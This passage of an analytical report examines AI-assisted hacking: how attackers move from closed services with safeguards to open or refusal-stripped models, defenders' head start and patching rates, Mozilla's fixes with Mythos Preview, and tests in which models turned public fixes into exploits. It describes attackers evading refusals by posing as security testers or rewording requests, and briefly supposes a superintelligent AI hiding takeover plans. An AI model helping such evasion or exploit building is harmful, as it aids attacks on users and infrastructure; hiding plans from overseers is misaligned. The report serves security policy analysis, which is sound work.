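|---|---|
| Give up | No increase at other services, and fewer attacks using AI |
| Find a way around | New accounts, or reworded versions of the same requests |
| Use another closed service | Similar requests at a competitor soon after the change |
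| Use an open model through a hosting company | Similar requests at the hosting company |
| Run an open model privately | No increase at any service, but open models on servers that police seize |

The best opportunity to measure this would come if one company suddenly changed its safeguards while its competitors left theirs alone. Researchers could then compare the companies before and after the change, much as Danaher and colleagues did when NBC left iTunes. The companies would have to share data about suspicious accounts, even though some are competitors. Even then, the data would miss most private use of open models.

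Researchers have measured how criminals who use ordinary malware switch tools, because each type of malware leaves recognisable traces. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, has been taking down criminal malware services since 2024. The security company Proofpoint found that some customers moved to Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data. Rhadamanthys then gained users until police disrupted it too in November 2025. Bumblebee, which installs other malware, returned within five months of its takedown.

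Switching malware took those criminals time because they had to rebuild their methods around a new program. Switching AI models is often easier because many harnesses work with models from several companies. A user may need to change only a few settings, although the new model may do the job less well.

### Which models have attackers chosen?

Some capable attackers have used closed models when they could have run open ones. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Like the hacker in the OALABS case, the group pretended its work was legitimate security testing. A state-backed group could presumably afford the hardware for an open-weight model, so it probably cared more about Claude's quality or convenience than about the risk that Anthropic would notice.

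Attackers have used open models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands to run on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. The malware accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers did not need their own copy, and Hugging Face could have cut off their access.

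There is much less evidence about the newest open models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says that people on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 as a hacking tool. Like the early forum posts about HexStrike AI, these discussions are evidence of interest, not of attacks. On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026).

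The lack of public cases is weak evidence that attackers aren't using GLM-5.3, because investigations take time and Z.ai can't see what people do with private copies. OALABS could identify the models in its case only because it had the hacker's files.

Altered copies of open models are easier to count than attacks. Fasano and colleagues say that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, and Hugging Face lists thousands of altered models in total. An attacker who wants a model without refusals can therefore easily find one, but these figures don't measure how many attackers have looked for one.

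Download counts are a poor measure of misuse here, as they were for Villager. They can also understate it, since a criminal may download a model once and use it in many attacks. Tom's Hardware says people make altered models mainly for simulated attacks in security testing, though the same models also work in real attacks.

### Does convenience keep attackers on closed services?

One view is that most people who misuse AI will stay with closed services, where safeguards can stop them. Anyone can open an account with a closed service in minutes, whereas Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. Casual misusers are unlikely to rent that much hardware to find out whether a model will help them. Litvak's study of older attack tools found that criminals tended to avoid free tools that were hard to use.

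Others expect attackers to switch to an open model as soon as one is good and cheap enough. Uren argues that the hacker in the OALABS case could now get the same results from Qwen 3.6, which he could run on his own machine, because ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, likewise wants the debate to stop focusing on keeping attackers away from frontier models.

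The evidence supports the first view's claim about convenience better than its claim about safeguards. Both the Addis Ababa hacker described by OALABS and the group that Anthropic linked to China kept using closed models, which helped them despite the safeguards. The model's refusals had not stopped the group linked to China, but Anthropic eventually detected it through monitoring and banned its accounts.

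These reports of attackers preferring closed models in 2025 are also a poor guide to what attackers will do when safeguards improve. An attacker has little reason to leave a service that almost never refuses him. If closed developers make refusals harder to avoid and require customers to prove who they are, more attackers will have a reason to put up with the inconvenience of an open model.

Open models are also becoming more convenient to use. Smaller ones are improving, and hosting companies let people use large ones without buying hardware. These companies can monitor requests and ban attackers' accounts, though a company that wants such customers may choose not to.

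Stronger safeguards probably deter some casual misusers, because many of them have neither the skill nor the motivation to look for another model. Skilled attackers are probably more likely to switch to an open model, since they can run one themselves and may earn enough from one successful attack to pay for it. They may also cause more harm per attack, so the number of people misusing closed models could fall a lot while damage falls much less.

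## Does a tool that trails the frontier still work against improving defences?

An attack tool that is half a year behind the best one still works on systems whose owners haven't fixed them in that time. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in its Firefox browser after getting early access to Claude Mythos Preview. But by October 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build attacks on every new version of Firefox by studying fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A rush of serious software flaws also came to light that month. Researchers with closed models found most of the prominent ones, and there is little public evidence that open models caused the damage that followed.

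### The case for a head start

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time it takes freely available models to match a frontier model's abilities. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. They can use the frontier model to find flaws, but much of what Toner suggests needs no AI, such as helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security or planning how the economy would recover from a large attack.

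Toner prefers this to trying to contain a dangerous ability permanently, because the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling. She compares the problem to a nuclear weapon needing less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough and inspectors have to watch every landowner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread, alongside efforts to limit its spread.

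Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new capability. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before the first closed model has it. Toner supports both but doesn't claim that they will be enough. The buffer could still be too short, or infrastructure operators could act too slowly. Somebody could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

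The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in mid-2026 is one estimate of how long the buffer lasts for security tasks. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, which gave those defenders a little under five months. Z.ai's two-week delay provided about a tenth of that time. A hospital outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview to check its own software, so it prepared mostly by installing fixes that others produced.

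### How much protection can a few months buy?

A fix protects people only once they install it. Assume that a fix is ready on the day defenders get the better model, and that the share of machines without it halves every h months. When an open model catches up after L months,

exposed share = 2^(−L/h)

| Time for the unpatched share to halve | Exposed after 4 months | After 5 months | After 8 months |
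|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 63% | 56% | 40% |
| 12 months | 79% | 75% | 63% |

Shortening the lag from eight months to four exposes another 23% of machines if h is six months, but only about 6% if h is one month. The length of the lag makes little difference to owners who patch within weeks or take many years, and matters most to those in between.

Measured patching often starts much faster than the patching in any row of the table. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Autopatch service takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. If the devices installed updates as soon as they received them, h would be about two days. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that, for a serious flaw in the web programming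 language PHP, the security company Wiz saw the number of vulnerable machines on the open internet fall by about 67% in the first week, which puts h at 4.4 days.

If owners of the PHP machines kept patching at that pace for five months, fewer than one in ten billion machines would still be vulnerable, which isn't believable. Patching slows down because the quickest owners finish first. In a more realistic hypothetical case, 90% of machines belong to owners who halve the unpatched share every week, and 10% belong to owners who take a year to halve it. After five months, 7.5% of all machines are still exposed, practically all of them in the slow group.

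The PHP figures also show signs of a slow group. A week after the announcement, nearly half of the affected organisations still had the flaw somewhere, even though two thirds of the machines were safe. An intruder may need only one machine to get into a network, so the count of organisations is probably more useful than the count of machines.

Plex, a program that people use to stream their own films from a home computer, shows how long slow updaters can stay exposed. Its makers released a fix for security flaws in early August. On 17 October, more than two months later and a day after a researcher publicly described the flaws, attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software on unpatched servers. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial control systems and medical devices to stay unpatched even longer, because their operators can often update them only at fixed times or have to wait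 for the manufacturer.

The calculation also understates the exposed share because it assumes that a fix is ready on the first day. Researchers built exploits for the PHP flaws in early August, but the PHP project released its fix about eleven weeks later, on 21 October. If every fix took that long, a five-month lag would leave only two and a half months for installing it. The exposed share would then rise from 3% to 18% if h is one month, and from 56% to 75% if h is six months.

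### Why can better tools help attackers first?

An attacker needs a flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws, and each side has the same independent chance p of finding any one of them, then the attacker can expect to have

usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

In a program with 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable ones when each side finds a tenth of them, 25 when each finds half, and 9 again when each finds nine tenths. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers up to the halfway point and defenders after it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019 and called it offensive-then-defensive scaling. They argued that growing investment on both sides favours attack while investment is low and defence once it is high enough.

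A head start helps defenders because it makes them more likely than attackers to have found any given flaw. If defenders have found 90 of 100 flaws by the time attackers can find half, attackers have 5 usable flaws (half of the remaining 10), instead of the 25 they would have if defenders had also found only half.

The formula probably overstates what attackers gain, because people with similar models tend to find the same flaws. For example, three teams using AI found the PHP flaws independently. But the formula also shows how hard it is for defenders to find every flaw that attackers find. Even if each side finds 99% of the 100 flaws, there is a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one that the defender missed. New code also brings new flaws.

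Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published when Firefox 150 came out in April, argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage over attackers: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) Until now, an attacker could spend months of expert work finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. If a model can cheaply find everything that an expert can, the attacker loses that advantage. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that humans could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. It had also seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it expects the supply of flaws to run out. The exception is code written by AI systems, which Mozilla says could become too complicated for people to understand.

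OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thinks it will be possible to patch every bug. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* quotes him as suggesting that AI models may find flaws that defenders don't normally expect a hacker to find, for instance in hardware. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* reports that Anthropic's deputy head of information security, Jason Clinton, worries that there won't be time to patch critical infrastructure.

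Clinton and Mozilla could both be right. Firefox is one program with a large security team and automatic updates, whereas infrastructure contains old software from many suppliers, some of it unmaintained. Altman's prediction does conflict with Mozilla's, because flaws that no human would think of could remain after the familiar ones run out. Mozilla's few months of experience with one browser is the only direct evidence either of them offers.

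### What did Mozilla do with early access?

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026. Throughout 2025 it had fixed 20 to 30 a month, and in February and March 2026 it fixed 60 to 70. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks the April total down by source:

| How the flaws came to light | Number fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
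| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Older techniques, such as feeding a program random input | About 37 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. Of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla's other security testing had missed one flaw, in how Firefox handles an old format, for 20 years.

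Mozilla credits the increase to both better models and a better harness. It had started with Claude Opus 4.6 in February and spent the next two months building the harness, which could write test cases, run them and discard false alarms. Once the system was working, Mozilla could easily replace one model with another. This suggests that a defender can use the months before a new model arrives to prepare for it, as Toner recommends.

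Counting fixes can exaggerate the gain in safety. A single high-severity flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser confines each website to a restricted process and an attacker needs further flaws to get out. Mozilla doesn't check whether someone could exploit each flaw, because it would rather spend the time fixing more flaws. Nobody knows how many of the 423 fixed flaws an attacker would have found and used.

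Failed attacks are better evidence of safety. Security researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's restricted process by tampering with shared objects in the more trusted part of the browser. Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of repairing each case. A change like that also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Mozilla later found in the logs of its AI tests that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

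Firefox is close to a best case because more than 100 people contributed code to the April effort, and few open-source projects have that many contributors. Project Glasswing as a whole led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to fix it, release the fix and persuade people to install it.

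### Can attackers learn from the fixes?

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. They can compare the old code with the new and write an exploit for machines that haven't been updated. This used to take experts weeks. WannaCry came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 flaws that were exploited after disclosure, and attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

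Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much faster AI models could do this work. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, its counterpart to Chrome's V8. The model built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built exploits for two. Half of the fixes had been public for at least 19 days before Mozilla shipped them to users, so a fast attacker would have had more than two weeks to exploit those bugs, even against people who updated promptly.

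The researchers then tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret. The model built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of them. Companies use such ratings, which are based on human attackers, to help decide what to patch first. However, Anthropic tested only its own models and had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so the June results showed what attackers would be able to do later.

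In October, Epoch AI tried a similar attack with an open model, GLM-5.3. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model only information that was public on the day each Firefox version came out. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 picked out the security fixes itself, without further help after its first instructions. For all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, it produced a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox.

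Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. But Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which is at least $16,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker who copied a finished set-up would pay closer to the lower figure, while one who started from nothing might pay closer to the higher one.

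A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed, also after about $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. GLM-5.3-Flash had an easier task when it built the $20 Chrome exploit that Kumari describes, because Anthropic told it which flaws to use, whereas Epoch's model had to find a way into the version people were running that day. Chrome users who update promptly are much safer from both kinds of attack than those who don't.

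| Test | Model | Target | Successes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview (closed) | Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own | 8 of 18 fixes | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview (closed) | Windows, for an attacker who already has an ordinary account | 8 of 21 fixes | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | The whole Firefox browser | 6 of 6 versions | About $1,000 per version, after set-up |
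| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | The whole Chrome browser | None | About $100,000 in total |

Six out of six doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 was better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic counted how many individual fixes the model could turn into exploits, while Epoch counted versions, each of which offers several fixes to try. If a model can exploit one fix in five and has ten to choose from, it has an 89% chance of succeeding with at least one (1 − 0.8^10). Mozilla's success therefore has an unwelcome side effect, because fixing more flaws at once also publishes more hints for attackers.

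The experiment weakens the simple preparation-time argument, which assumes that defenders use the better model to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Finding an unknown flaw is harder than understanding a published fix, so an open model can be months behind at the first task and still good enough for the second. Even users who install every update the day it arrives are at risk, because the attack works before the update is released. Mozilla was already releasing a new version about once a week during the experiment, and the model needed at most two days.

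Defenders can still shorten the patch gap considerably. Epoch suggests keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to the main release. An attacker who needs two days to prepare has 17 days to strike if the gap is 19 days, but only five if it is seven. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder. Xiao and colleagues go further and recommend rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent whole types of flaw, though that takes far longer than five months.

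### What happened in October 2026?

People in the security industry called the month "Black October" after several serious problems became public within days of each other. The worst was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server. About 70% of the websites whose programming language outsiders can identify use PHP.

News coverage makes it easy to confuse disclosed flaws with attempted attacks and actual damage. According to the Center for AI Safety, Google's threat researchers found that the number of flaws disclosed each month had doubled during the year because of AI. Disclosures rise when defenders are doing well, because reported flaws can be fixed, so the number could double without any increase in successful attacks.

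Attempted attacks also rose quickly. Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers* quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, as saying it saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions. Details had leaked before the fix was ready. However, an automated program can send thousands of requests to servers that aren't vulnerable, and Cloudflare had begun blocking known attempts about nine hours before the announcement.

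Confirmed damage was much smaller. Hacktron, which uses AI to look for software flaws, listed what was known about each problem at the end of the month:

| Problem | Date of fix | Attempts | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Millions | Attackers took over 24 firewalls and a management server |
| Brotli, a component of Node.js and other software | 21 October | The American government lists it as exploited | Few public details. One documented attack failed in all 50 laboratory replays |
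| Plex | Early August | Confirmed by Plex | Cryptocurrency miners and other malware, with no count of victims |
| GitLab, flaw fixed earlier in October | 12 October | Detected by GitLab | Alpine Linux was a target and found no evidence that the attack succeeded |
| GitLab, second flaw | 21 October | None reported | None reported |
| eMudhra, which issues website certificates | Chrome blocked its weak keys on 17 October | None confirmed | None confirmed |

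The 24 firewalls were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation linked to the American government. Britain also took 32 government services offline as a precaution, mostly so that staff could install the update, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Some damage will be missing from the table, since a careful intruder can stay hidden for months.

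AI helped to find the PHP flaws, but mostly through closed models. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that researchers at the security company Calif worked with OpenAI's models, while Wiz used models from its owner, Google. Researchers had known about some of the underlying weaknesses for years without being able to build a working attack. In this case closed models gave defenders the early warning that Toner hoped for, and the trouble came from the leak and the speed of patching.

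There is less evidence about which models attackers used. The firm that discovered the 24 hacked firewalls saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The Center for AI Safety also describes a criminal who used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and a hacker who used a tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. These cases are good evidence that attackers now use AI on a large scale, but they don't count as harm from open models unless investigators find that the attackers used one.

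One small test suggests why open models may have played a limited part in the PHP attacks. A PHP2Shell exploit written for one server rarely works on another, so the attacker has to adapt it each time. In Hacktron's *php2shell*, a researcher gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a new server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open model GLM-5.3 got partway but hadn't broken into the server after more than 20 hours, and two other open models failed at the first step. The test covered only one server, and Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

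GLM-5.3 did much better against Firefox than against PHP, perhaps because an attack on a browser is easier to reuse. Millions of people run the same version of Firefox, so one exploit can work against many of them. Web servers that run PHP differ in their other software and settings, which gives them some accidental protection. More tests are needed to establish this explanation, because the two experiments also differed in how much help the model had.

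Hacktron also offers an explanation unrelated to models. Breaking into a company risks prison and doesn't by itself make money, because stolen code and customer records are hard to sell. Hacktron notes that recent attackers have instead gone after cryptocurrency and access to paid AI services, which they can turn into money directly. If that is right, cheaper exploits will lead to more theft of such assets before they lead to attacks on a wider range of targets.

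### Would an open version of Mythos have been manageable?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Early in October, Lambert replied that little had changed since GLM-5.3's release. He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in risk.

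The disclosures later that month made him nervous about his earlier post. On 30 October he wrote that he still largely agreed with it but should have said what he meant by "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard, which was happening, and public infrastructure going down, which was not. He didn't treat a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as a turning point, because that industry has had large thefts for years.

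The release of GLM-5.3 doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla and other members of Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview to fix flaws for months. An open release in April would have given attackers the same model on the same day. Lambert's view predicts a quiet September, but we would also expect that if the defenders' head start had worked. One month is also a short test, because attackers need time to learn how to use a new tool.

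Anthropic's warning is also hard to test, because "could be severe" specifies no amount of damage and no date. Lambert was right to ask for a claim that could turn out to be false, and his own distinction provides one. His position will be hard to defend if investigators trace an attack that causes widespread failures of power, hospitals or payments to an open model. The stronger warnings will look exaggerated if a year passes with open models at this level and no such attack.

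Astral Codex Ten argues that the world can wait to see whether tools that trail the frontier still work, at least for criminals. Criminals hack people every day, so an increase would show up in the losses while there was still time to respond. Waiting for proof would be foolish with a superintelligent AI that wanted to take power, because it would hide its plans until it was ready. The argument is less reassuring about governments, which sometimes break into networks and do nothing visible for years.

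Saxe worries less about any single exploit than about everything criminals do to break into a victim's network, stay there, spread through it, and buy and sell access. A private model could help with all of this, with nobody monitoring it. If he is right, the damage would come from ordinary break-ins becoming easier and more common, and we could learn little about that from Mozilla's fixes or Epoch's experiment.

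### Do defenders need open models too?

When selected defenders get new abilities first, other defenders have to wait for them. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, because without them only a few well-resourced organisations would have the best abilities. The company's own use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in is an example of a defender using an open model. Hugging Face also recommends AI agents that need human approval for certain steps, so that people stay in control.

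This argument supports giving defenders strong models more than it supports releasing the weights. A closed developer could give more organisations access, as OpenAI did for the researchers who found the PHP flaws. But they would need the developer's approval, and a hospital or a small software project may never get it or even apply. Defenders can use an open model without approval and without sending confidential code to another company. However, attackers get the model at the same time, so defenders who depend on it have no time to prepare.

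An open model also doesn't solve the shortage of people. Volunteers did much of the work on PHP's fixes, and the first release didn't cover older versions that many sites still use. The Czech programmer Ondřej Surý helped provide updates for those. The people who run Alpine Linux know software well, but they twice thought they had closed the hole in their GitLab server when they hadn't. The first time, they had installed the wrong version, and the second time, their copy of GitLab lacked a component that the fix depended on.
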